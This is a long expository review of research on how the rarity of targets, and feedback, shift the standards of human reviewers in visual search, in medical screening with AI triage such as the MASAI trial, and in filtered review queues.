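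How long people search also depends on how quickly they usually find targets. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used an eye-tracker to add a target to a display unnoticed, about two or four seconds into the search. When targets appeared earlier, people inspected fewer objects in displays without a target before giving up. In one two-second condition they gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment without the manipulation. If this carries over to review queues, a filter that settles the obvious positives might lead people to search longer, because the positives that remain take longer to find.

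### Hasty key presses, moving targets and wandering attention

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many misses happened because people, after hundreds of "absent" answers, pressed the usual key even as they noticed the target. To test this, they let a second group of ten people press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of targets at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, much like the first group. After corrections, the rates were 4%, 10% and 10%. Of the corrections, 94% turned a miss into a hit.

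People in the first group also seemed to answer in haste. They answered 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. After a miss they slowed by 161 milliseconds, so they probably knew they had made a mistake, although nobody had told them.

Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Each person saw only 20 targets at 2% prevalence, and the miss rate after corrections was still two and a half times as high as at 50% prevalence, though the difference was not statistically significant.

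Haste also explains fewer misses in difficult searches. When Wolfe's group used luggage X-rays in 2007 and penalised volunteers for answering too fast, the volunteers slowed down but still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have waited before starting to search, which would avoid the penalty without making the search more thorough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced slowing among six changes that Wolfe's group tried without success; only short bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection. Slips of the hand probably matter most to reviewers who clear simple images every few seconds. Fleck and Mitroff report that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their own volunteers averaged under three seconds.

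Becker and colleagues questioned the role of quitting in a different way. Their 193 online participants looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. In one version, each display stayed still for six seconds. In the other, shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes without a break, and participants pressed a key only when they saw a target. The moving version had no separate trials to give up on, so the prevalence effect should have shrunk if early quitting caused most of it.

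The prevalence effect did not shrink detectably. Across the two versions, people found 48.4% of targets when 40% of displays or time segments contained one, and 43.5% when 10% did. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an activation threshold, which is how closely an object must resemble the target before the searcher examines it. This could explain why people never look at many of the targets they miss, even when they have no option to quit.

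That is a plausible addition, but it doesn't rule out early quitting in ordinary review. The effect was only five points, so a difference between versions would be hard to detect, and the study did not track eye movements. With still displays, participants also answered "absent" faster when targets were rare (3.94 seconds versus 4.20), as expected if they had lowered their quitting threshold. Most review queues consist of separate cases, so reviewers can stop searching a case too soon.

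People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 volunteers' minds wandered during searches at 10% and 50% prevalence, and attributed most misses of rare targets to this. Mind wandering could act alongside the two thresholds, since a distracted person might both stop early and fail to recognise a target in view.

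### Professionals

The strongest evidence from clinical practice comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough to leave prevalence almost unchanged. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 exams in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe plots these results beside those of the 2005 volunteers, and both groups had fewer false alarms and more misses at low prevalence.

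Using the same cancers in both readings makes the comparison much stronger. But the readings differed in more than prevalence, because the second was an experiment and no woman's care depended on it. The clinical miss rate comes from only 50 cancers, so it could easily be off by six or seven percentage points in either direction.

In the same year, Wolfe and three colleagues reported a test of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in every block except the fourth, where half did. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth block than in the first three, but that block also gave them feedback, so the effects of prevalence and feedback are hard to separate. Godwin (2009) also found a prevalence effect in airport screeners. In 2011, Evans and colleagues reported more misses at low prevalence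 among cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cervical cancer. A grant abstract from Wolfe's laboratory on Grantome lists cytology, baggage screening and breast screening as fields where the group has documented the pattern.

Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease in medical images. Fleck and Mitroff cite the study as evidence that radiologists' slower work protects them from the prevalence effect. But the studies may have measured different things. If accuracy means discriminability, Wolfe's group also found no effect on it, and readers could still have become stricter about reporting disease and missed more cases.

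The more cautious filter of Bernstein and colleagues would raise prevalence from 0.76% to about 1.1% and leave about 815 cancers in the queue. It would break even only if the shorter queue helped radiologists find 30 more cancers. Misses fell by about 14 percentage points per tenfold rise in prevalence among the 2005 volunteers, and the breast screening experiment implies a fall of about 9 points if clinical prevalence was around 0.4%. At those rates, higher prevalence would help radiologists find only 12 to 19 more cancers. This rough estimate assumes that misses fall steadily with the logarithm of prevalence and that radiologists notice and respond to such a small change. It suggests that Bernstein and colleagues' hypothetical recovery of 30% of the missed cancers is optimistic if prevalence is the only thing helping radiologists.

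### Rare kinds of target

Some kinds of positive can be rare even in a queue with plenty of positives. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues put a target in half of the displays but made one target letter four times as common as the other. People found 41.4% of the common letters and 36.8% of the rare ones. They could not have quit earlier on displays with the rare letter, because they did not know which letter would appear.

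Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no such effect in radiologists. Ten radiologists and ten novices each viewed 2,000 lung scan images for up to a second apiece. Half the images contained one of three kinds of lesion, which differed in frequency and seriousness. They included bullae, which are air pockets that often need no follow-up, and ground-glass nodules, which are hazy spots that can be early cancer.

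| Lesion | Prevalence | Missed by novices | Missed by radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulla | 40% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 11.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless lesion most often, which suggests that knowing which lesions matter can outweigh how often they appear. The result is encouraging, but the lesions were easy to tell from healthy tissue and the radiologists' d′ was above 4, so they had little room to get worse. Novices' misses rose as lesions became rarer, but their results varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

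At much lower frequencies, the gap can be very large. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 kinds of item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the items themselves, since the rare and common ones were different objects.

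Mammograms contain similarly rare signs. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, which appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. With its threshold at 7, the Norwegian filter would clear 71% of all exams. Even if it kept every exam with architectural distortion, those exams would make up less than 0.18% of the queue.

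## How feedback decides which way reviewers' standards drift

In visual search experiments, people become stricter about calling something a target when targets are rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported the reverse in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They found that people widen a category to include borderline cases as its members become rare, and named this prevalence-induced concept change. A manager who puts a filter in front of reviewers needs to know which effect to expect, because stricter reviewers miss more positives and reviewers whose category widens raise more false alarms.

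### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6% by the 351st. Students in the stable group judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. Students who saw fewer blue dots over time began to call colours from the middle of the range blue that they had earlier called not blue.

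Levari and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the shift. They told students that blue dots would become less common, asked them to judge consistently, and offered $10 to the five most consistent, but the shift appeared every time. In the paper's statistical model, it was about 30% smaller among students who could win the bonus than among those who had no special instructions, but larger among students who heard only the request to be consistent. With about 23 students in each group, those differences may be due to chance. In another version, blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the dots shown, and students counted a narrower range of colors as blue.

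The same thing happened with more complex judgements. When 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces, threatening faces became rare for about half of them, and those students began to see neutral faces as threats. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, a third ambiguous and a third harmless, according to ratings from an online panel. The unethical share then fell to 4% for some students, and they began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. This task is the closest in the paper to content moderation, because people judged written cases against a loosely worded standard and took as long as they liked.

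None of these tasks has an objectively correct answer, so Levari and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c. A luggage search has one, because the bag either contains a weapon or does not. Most search studies also show many objects in one image, while Levari's students judged one item at a time.

### The same dots, with and without feedback

Levari and Wolfe, whose results seemed to conflict, found in a joint study that feedback explained much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged the blue and purple dots in two runs of 600. In only one of the runs, they learned after each answer whether it was right. Blue dots made up half of the first 200 in each run and a tenth of the rest.

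When blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they did not. Discriminability hardly changed in either run, so the difference came from a shift in their criterion. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results with one exception. People who had done the feedback run first kept the stricter standard they had just learned and showed no widening afterwards.

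Feedback in this study showed people both how rare the blue dots were and where the experimenters had put the boundary between blue and purple. Without feedback, people put the boundary in different places. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether knowing the base rate or having a fixed boundary stopped the category from widening.

### Moles, blood cells and faces

With medical images, feedback still makes people stricter at low prevalence, but the widening seen without feedback mostly disappears. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) used a phone app on which 803 people, many of them medical students, sorted photographs of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, of which 50% or 20% were melanomas. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and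 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, picked out blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. The prevalence of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through each run.

The table gives the average criterion without feedback. Higher numbers mean a stricter standard.

| Group, judging without feedback | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
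| Skin lesions, all participants | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, novices who began without feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blood cells, novices who had just had feedback | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Blood cells, professionals who began without feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, professionals who had just had feedback | 0.55 | 0.51 |

None of the changes within a row is statistically significant, though four of the five are toward a wider category. The differences between rows are much larger, so what people had learned earlier mattered more than the cases they were judging.

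Failing to adjust the criterion when prevalence changes can be a mistake. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best c would be 0 at 50% prevalence and, for the professionals, whose d′ was roughly 1.6, about 0.9 at 20% prevalence. The professionals moved noticeably in that direction only with feedback, and even then their criterion rose less than the novices' did. Professionals who began without feedback already had a conservative standard, which Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe think may come from years of working where blast cells are rare.

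Face matching gives similar results. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. When pairs of different people were rare, viewers missed more of them, but only if they received feedback after each pair. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, found that feedback made this effect worse for people checking photo IDs, and lowered discriminability as well as shifting the criterion. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two face-matching studies in which the frequency of mismatches made no significant difference to performance.

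### Feedback in visual search

Searching for a target among other objects could work differently from judging a single item. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested this by having people search for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets in the 20% blocks and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but made more false alarms in the 20% blocks.

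Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change, but they fit that interpretation only partly, because a more liberal criterion should also have reduced misses. More false alarms with the same number of misses would lower d′, so something besides the criterion may have changed. The result comes from a conference abstract, and the two experiments had different participants.

Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis covers visual search more broadly. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). To put the studies on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation among people. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

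The average g for the criterion was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. This is a very large shift, but g is measured in standard deviations. If people's criteria had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, c would change by about 0.5. For discriminability, g was 0.13, and the interval included zero.

Studies that gave feedback after every trial had a larger criterion shift, by 0.97 (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Judging from the sizes of Caruso and colleagues' regressions, 22 of the 62 effects came from searches with such feedback, 34 from searches with none, and 6 from searches with a summary after each block. If every effect counted equally, the average g would be about −1.5 without feedback and −2.4 with it. These figures are rough because the actual analysis gives more weight to the more precise studies. They suggest that in visual search, people usually become stricter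 with or without feedback, but feedback affects how far their standards move.

One reason may be that searchers often recognise a target with certainty. Someone who finds a gun in a bag knows it without feedback, and after a hundred bags has a fair idea of how rare guns are. A person deciding whether a bluish dot is blue has no such certainty. Cox's letter search does not fit this explanation well, because a T is as unmistakable as a gun and misses still did not rise without feedback. Knowing the base rate from other sources also seems to matter. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite a study in which people were told the prevalence before each block and became stricter at low prevalence without any feedback.

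The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about feedback than about the criterion shift. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions and found two significant results, when chance would produce about one. They had predicted the feedback result in advance, which helps, but its p-value is 0.034. The regression also compares different studies, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Experiments that tested the same people with and without feedback, such as those by Lyu and colleagues in 2021, are more convincing on this point.

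The size of the average shift is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts. Journals may have published small studies mainly when they found a big effect, in which case −1.80 overstates the average shift. Caruso and colleagues also found roughly 140 effects that met their criteria but could use fewer than half of them, because the publications reported too little data.

### Learning the base rate from errors

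Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep some quantity constant as prevalence changes, and that feedback determines which quantities they can track. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and so classifies 84% of both positives and negatives correctly. At 50% prevalence, 100 cases produce about 8 misses and 8 false alarms, and the reviewer calls half of the cases positive. If prevalence drops to 10% and the reviewer's standard does not change, 100 cases produce fewer than 2 misses and about 14 false alarms, and the reviewer calls about 23 cases positive.

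With feedback, the reviewer sees that nearly all the errors are now false alarms and becomes stricter to avoid them. A reviewer who wanted equal numbers of misses and false alarms would raise c to about 0.7. Total errors would fall from 16 to 8 per 100 cases, but the share of positives missed would rise from 16% to 39%. Without feedback, the reviewer notices only how rarely the answer seems to be "positive" and may suspect that the standard has become too strict. To say "positive" to half of the cases again, the reviewer would have to lower c to about −0.9, which would produce false alarms on 45% of the negatives. People in the experiments did become more lenient, but by much less than this.

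Wolfe's skin-lesion study supports the idea that feedback teaches a base rate. People were stricter in the block after one with feedback at 20% prevalence, and more liberal after one with feedback at 50%. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the time between blocks made no significant difference, even though some people returned a day or more later. A block without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

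The content of the feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading experiment by Kunar's group in which summaries after each block exaggerated how many cancers readers had missed. Readers became more willing to report cancer at low prevalence, reversing the usual effect.

### Fitting answers to the range of cases

A second explanation does not depend on reviewers' beliefs about prevalence. In the range-frequency model, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, people judge an item partly by where it falls between the lowest and highest items they have seen and partly by its rank among them. The title of a 2022 paper by Levari (listed on PhilArchive) states its conclusion: *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*.

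A dot 35% of the way from the purplest colour to the bluest shows how this would work. When all colours are equally common, 35% of dots are less blue than this one, so its position and its rank are both 35%, and a person who calls the upper half blue says "not blue". When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, the dot's position is still 35%, but its rank rises to about 66%. If position and rank count equally, the average is about 50%, which puts the dot at the boundary of blue. Someone who went by position alone would not shift.

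The range-frequency model explains why warnings failed in Levari's first set of experiments, because a dot's rank depends on the dots people see and not on what they expect. The explanation based on monitoring one's answers doesn't easily account for this result, because students who knew that blue dots were becoming rarer had no reason to think their own standard had slipped.

This account fits the medical images less well. By the same arithmetic, a fall to 20% prevalence should move the boundary from 50% to about 38% of the way along the range, almost as far as a fall to 6% would. Yet people who judged moles and blood cells without feedback barely shifted their boundaries. Perhaps training or labelled examples had given them a fixed idea of what a melanoma or a blast cell looks like, which is harder to form for "blue" or "unethical". Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that the widening is most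 consistent where there is no clear standard for the right answer.

### When the truth comes late, for few cases or never

These experiments mostly lowered prevalence, while a filter that clears negatives raises it. With immediate feedback, reviewers of the filtered queue should become more liberal, which is the direction the best cut-off moves. Without feedback, they may not adjust at all. Levari's students even narrowed their category when blue dots became more common, and the same response would make reviewers stricter as positives became more frequent.

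The blood-cell study comes close to testing this change. Novices who started with the feedback run learned a strict standard while blast cells made up 20% of the images. They then judged images without feedback, and half of the first 120 showed blast cells. Their criterion stayed near 0.9 throughout, which at their d′ of roughly 0.7 means missing about 70% of the blast cells. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe a similar arrangement in hospitals, where an automated analyser often screens blood samples first, so technologists see a higher share of abnormal cells and pathologists a higher share still.

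In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to come to light. Lyu and colleagues said in 2021 that the effects of delayed and incomplete feedback were unknown. Caruso and colleagues found no effect of feedback summaries after each block, but all six results came from one publication. If a standard learned with feedback persists, as it did in Wolfe's study, initial training may matter more than the occasional results that arrive later. Weatherford and colleagues note that people who check IDs typically get feedback during training but rarely on the job. However, Wolfe's study lasted only six days, so it doesn't show whether a standard learned in training would last through months of work.

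Feedback on only some cases may be worse than none. Wolfe points out that airport staff who open a suspicious bag find out whether they were right, but probably never hear about a weapon they let through. In the example with a d′ of 2 and 10% prevalence, such a reviewer would learn of 8 correct detections and 14 false alarms per 100 cases, but not of any misses. If reviewers try to balance their errors, they would keep getting stricter about what they flag, because false alarms are the only errors they see. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

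For some decisions, such as whether a comment counts as harassment, no later event will settle the answer. The closest comparison is Levari's study, in which students judged 240 research proposals in one sitting, though it is a weak guide to moderators who work from a written policy for months. If software deletes the blatant violations and leaves the rest to people, violations may become rarer in the queue and reviewers may begin to remove milder comments. The share of comments they remove could then hold steady, and a manager who looked only at that share would not notice either change.

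## How reviewers' decisions change when the machine selects their cases

Reviewers' decisions change, sometimes a great deal, when a filter selects their cases. Most studies cannot isolate the effect of the case mix, because reviewers usually know that software selected the cases and may also see its scores.

### A reading list that is half cancers

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a set of exams with far more cancers than they normally see. It contained the screening mammograms of 758 women, taken at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years of the exam, and the other half stayed healthy. Hospital records showed the original readings, in which two radiologists judged each exam and, if either flagged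 it, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. For the study, three breast radiologists repeated this procedure without being told how many of the women had cancer. At least six weeks later they read the exams again, this time with the output of a commercial AI system in view.

The table gives the results after the discussions, along with d′ and c calculated from them.

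| Reading | Cancers recalled | Healthy women not recalled | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary screening | 232 of 379 (61%) | 373 of 379 (98%) | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, without software | 307 of 379 (81%) | 255 of 379 (67%) | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with software | 284 of 379 (75%) | 326 of 379 (86%) | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was on the list and subconsciously lowered their standard, because each flag was more likely to find something. Their criterion did move a long way in that direction. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c on a list that is half cancers would be 0, and the radiologists ended up slightly on the liberal side of that. Misses fell from 39% to 19%, close to the improvement Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found in their breast screening experiment.

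By the standard formula, though, d′ also fell by almost half, so the criterion does not seem to be the only thing that changed. One likely reason is that the study radiologists could not see earlier mammograms and did not know about previous biopsies or symptoms the women had reported. Earlier images are especially useful for avoiding false alarms. In the Scottish GEMINI study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, recorded why senior readers dismissed 1,290 exams that software had flagged. For 54% of these exams, the reason was that they showed no notable change from earlier images.

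The formula may also exaggerate the fall, because it assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide. If they were, a shift in the cut-off alone would change the z values of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by the same amount. Between ordinary screening and the study without software, z rose by 1.70 for false alarms but only 0.59 for hits. A shift in the cut-off alone would produce these changes if the cancer curve were 2.9 times (1.70/0.59) as wide as the healthy one. That ratio is plausible, since the hit rate, false-alarm rate and area under the curve of the Dutch screening radiologists imply a ratio of about 2.8 when the widths are allowed to differ.

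The third row of the table allows a rough check. If the cancer curve is 2.9 times as wide, radiologists who recall 14% of healthy women, as these did with the software, should catch 74.5% of the cancers. They caught 74.9%. The match may be partly luck, since the missing images should have made the radiologists worse and the software should have made them better. But it means the low d′ is weak evidence that the list impaired their ability to recognise cancer, because a large change of standard, with little or no change in ability, would produce much the same numbers.

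It is also uncertain how much of the change in standard came from prevalence. No woman's recall depended on the study radiologists' decisions, so their false alarms had no consequences. In ordinary screening, at least one reader had flagged 17 of the healthy women, and the discussions cleared 11 of them. In the study without software, readers flagged 126 healthy women and the discussions cleared only 2. The radiologists might well have cleared more if a recall had meant anxiety and further tests for the woman. The original and study radiologists were also different people, so individual habits could explain part of the gap.

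The list differs from a filtered queue in two other ways, which work in opposite directions. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues picked the healthy women at random, so most of those women's exams were as easy as usual. A filter would have removed the easy exams, and radiologists with the same standard would have raised false alarms on a larger share of the rest. But the list also had a much higher share of cancers than any plausible filter would produce. If cancer affects fewer than 1 in 100 women in ordinary screening, the list multiplied the odds of cancer by about a hundred or more, while the Norwegian filter that cleared 71% of exams multiplied them by 3.4. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues acknowledge that their enrichment was extreme.

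### Getting the common class wrong

Pesenti and colleagues isolated the effect of the case mix much better, although they studied volunteers classifying galaxies instead of radiologists looking for cancers. They built a pool of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies from images that a learning-to-defer method had passed to people. Each of the 226 participants sorted 150 images, of which 90%, 50% or 10% were smooth, depending on the group. Because all three groups drew on the same pool, their images were about equally hard and only the proportions differed. Participants saw six examples of each class and did four practice trials, but never learned whether an answer was right.

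The table shows how often each group was right. The two figures marked "about" are inferred from Pesenti and colleagues' overall averages, and the last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Right on smooth | Right on non-smooth | Right overall | Answered "smooth" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% | 57% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% | 47% |
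| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% | 39% |

People did worst on whichever class filled their queue. They were ten points less accurate overall in the skewed queues than in the balanced one, yet the main effect of condition in the team's statistical model was far from significant (p = 0.735). These results are compatible because the main effect gives the two classes similar weight, and on that basis the three groups' accuracies were 74%, 75% and 72%. Skew helped people on the rare class about as much as it hurt them on the common one, but overall accuracy fell because nine out of ten cases belonged to the common class. A manager would notice the loss by counting wrong decisions but not by averaging accuracy across the two classes.

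In signal detection terms, d′ stays between about 1.2 and 1.4 in all three groups, so the groups could tell the galaxies apart about equally well. The criterion for answering "smooth" moves from about −0.2 when smooth galaxies were rare to 0.4 when they were common. The volunteers therefore required more evidence for an answer when it was correct more often, whereas the best criterion would require less. If the two skewed groups had made errors at the balanced group's rates, they would have answered "smooth" 67% and 27% of the time, but their actual answers were closer to an even split.

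Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this is a version of the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered B five times in a row may doubt the sixth B and change it, because a run of identical answers doesn't look like a real exam. The team looked at every trial on which a participant switched from one answer to the other. For each extra identical answer before a switch, the odds that the switch was correct fell by about 8% in the mostly smooth queue and about 5% in the mostly non-smooth one. They did not fall in the balanced queue.

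This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern could arise without anyone reacting to a run. Suppose each answer depends only on the image on the screen. In the mostly smooth queue, a long run of identical answers is nearly always a run of "smooth", so the switch that ends it is to "non-smooth", and only about 20% of the "non-smooth" answers in that queue are right. After a run of one or two answers, the switch is at least as likely to be to "smooth", and 98% of those answers are right. With the error rates in the table, switches would be right 64% of the time after a run of one answer, 43% after five and 27% after ten. In a balanced queue, the two kinds of switch are about equally likely to be right, so accuracy would hardly depend on run length.

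Prevalence-induced concept change predicts the same errors. If people widen "non-smooth" when non-smooth galaxies are rare, they will misjudge more of the smooth ones, and the reverse will happen in the other queue. The lack of feedback and the vague boundary between the classes both favour this explanation, because Levari and colleagues found the widening under those conditions. The experiment can't separate the two accounts, but one that warned people about the proportions could. A person who knows that 90% of the images are smooth has no reason to distrust a long run of "smooth" answers, so a warning should remove the test-taker's effect. Warnings did not stop Levari's students from widening their categories. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be an easy remedy if they are right about the cause but might not work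 otherwise.

The volunteers shifted against the prevalence of their queue, while the Karolinska radiologists shifted with it, though neither group received feedback. This is possibly because some cancers are unmistakable, so a radiologist who sees ten obvious tumours in the first thirty exams can infer that cancer is common in the list. The volunteers were wrong on a quarter of the images even in the balanced queue, so they had no reliable way to tell how skewed their queue was, and their accuracy stayed flat from the first 50 images to the last 50.

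This result is a problem for learning to defer, because these methods tend to send people the class that was scarce in training. If reviewers behave like the volunteers, they will do worst on the class that the software could not handle. But the volunteers are a limited guide to professionals. They were members of the public who worked through one short session, and they never saw the most ambiguous images, because the team had removed every image on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed.

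### Readers who see the machine's score

In most deployed systems, the software both selects the cases and shows reviewers its assessment of them. The second session at Karolinska suggests how strongly that assessment can influence reviewers. The AI system's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, and on its own the system flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy exams. When the radiologists could see its output, their rates moved towards the system's. They added only 6 flags and withdrew 168, of which 111 were on healthy women and 57 on women with cancer.

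The radiologists deferred to the software selectively. Of the 168 flags they withdrew, 161 were on exams they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they hardly ever withdrew one on an exam rated 4 or 5. They also withdrew flags for subtle signs such as asymmetry more readily than flags for calcifications. After the discussions, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without the software and caught 16 they had missed without it.

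The high share of cancers went with more recalls, and the software's score then reduced them. In a trial where readers experience both influences, the recall rate reflects their combined effect, which could be close to zero even if each effect is large.

The largest trial of such a system, MASAI, deliberately combined the two. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden either to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The software therefore cleared no exams by itself, but it sorted them into work lists with very different shares of cancer, and readers could see the score both in the list and on the image. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted the scores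 to influence readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on exams they knew to be low-risk and to miss fewer cancers in those they knew to be high-risk.

The table shows what happened to the first 39,996 women in the AI group, leaving out 306 whose exams the software could not score.

| Software score | Exams | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value of recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
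| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, except the highest 1% | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| Highest 1% | 490 | 189 (39%) | 136 | 72% |

Among women without a cancer found at screening, radiologists recalled 0.8% of those with scores 1–7 and 7.8% of those with a score of 10. The rate was 1.5% both in the control group, whose exams had no score, and in the AI group as a whole. The readers may have become stricter on the low-risk list and more liberal on the high-risk one, as the designers hoped, but readers with one fixed standard would also recall more high-scoring exams, because those exams look more suspicious to anybody. A fair comparison would need control exams with the same scores, and the software never analysed the control exams.

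Other features of the trial also affect the table. Lång and colleagues told readers to recall every woman in the highest 1% except for obvious false alarms, but readers recalled only 39% of that group. Only exams scored 10 get a second reader, which by itself raises their recall rate. Some women are recalled for symptoms such as a lump, whatever their mammogram looks like. These cases made up 26% of recalls at scores 1–9 but only 3% at score 10, so part of the poor predictive value at low scores does not reflect how radiologists read the images.

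Radiologists found only about one cancer per 5,000 exams on the low-risk list (scores 1–7). If the low-prevalence effect operates there, they are more likely to miss the few cancers that the software scored too low, and with single reading no second radiologist checks the exam.

The trial's overall results favored the AI group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 338 cancers among 53,043 women in that group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The AI group had slightly more recalls (2.1% against 1.9%) and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765), and the positive predictive value of a recall was 30.5% against 25.5%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. According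 to Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading*, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

A simple shift in the criterion can't produce this result, because a more liberal criterion would have lowered specificity. By the formula, d′ rises from about 2.8 to 3.0, but the readers need not have become better at seeing cancers. If they loosened their criterion on high-scoring exams and tightened it on low-scoring ones, the false alarms would move to the part of the stream where most cancers are, and the programme would find more cancers with the same number of false alarms. In the first report, a third of all false alarms in the AI group came from the 7% of exams with a score of 10. Such a shift is the "beneficial bias" that Hernström and colleagues intended.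 But the software also marked suspicious spots on exams with scores 8–10, and the marks could have produced the same gain by pointing out tumours that radiologists had overlooked. The trial has no group that saw the scores but not the marks, or a sorted list without either.

The gain from AI support seems to have grown during the trial. Reading with AI support found 20% more cancers than ordinary reading in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Subtracting the first report's counts from the final ones leaves about 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 women. With numbers this small, much of the difference may be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it as follow-up tests on recalled women confirmed cancers. If so, the radiologists' standards depended on feedback about the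 cases they recalled, and a study of a few weeks would miss the change.

### When nobody reads the low-risk exams

Of these studies, Elías-Cabot's trial in Córdoba is the closest to a strictly filtered queue, because no radiologist opened the low-risk exams under the AI strategy. Under that strategy, radiologists read a little over a third of the exams and recalled about 15% of those they read, compared with 4.8% under ordinary reading. About 2% of the exams they read led to a cancer diagnosis, about three times the share under ordinary reading.

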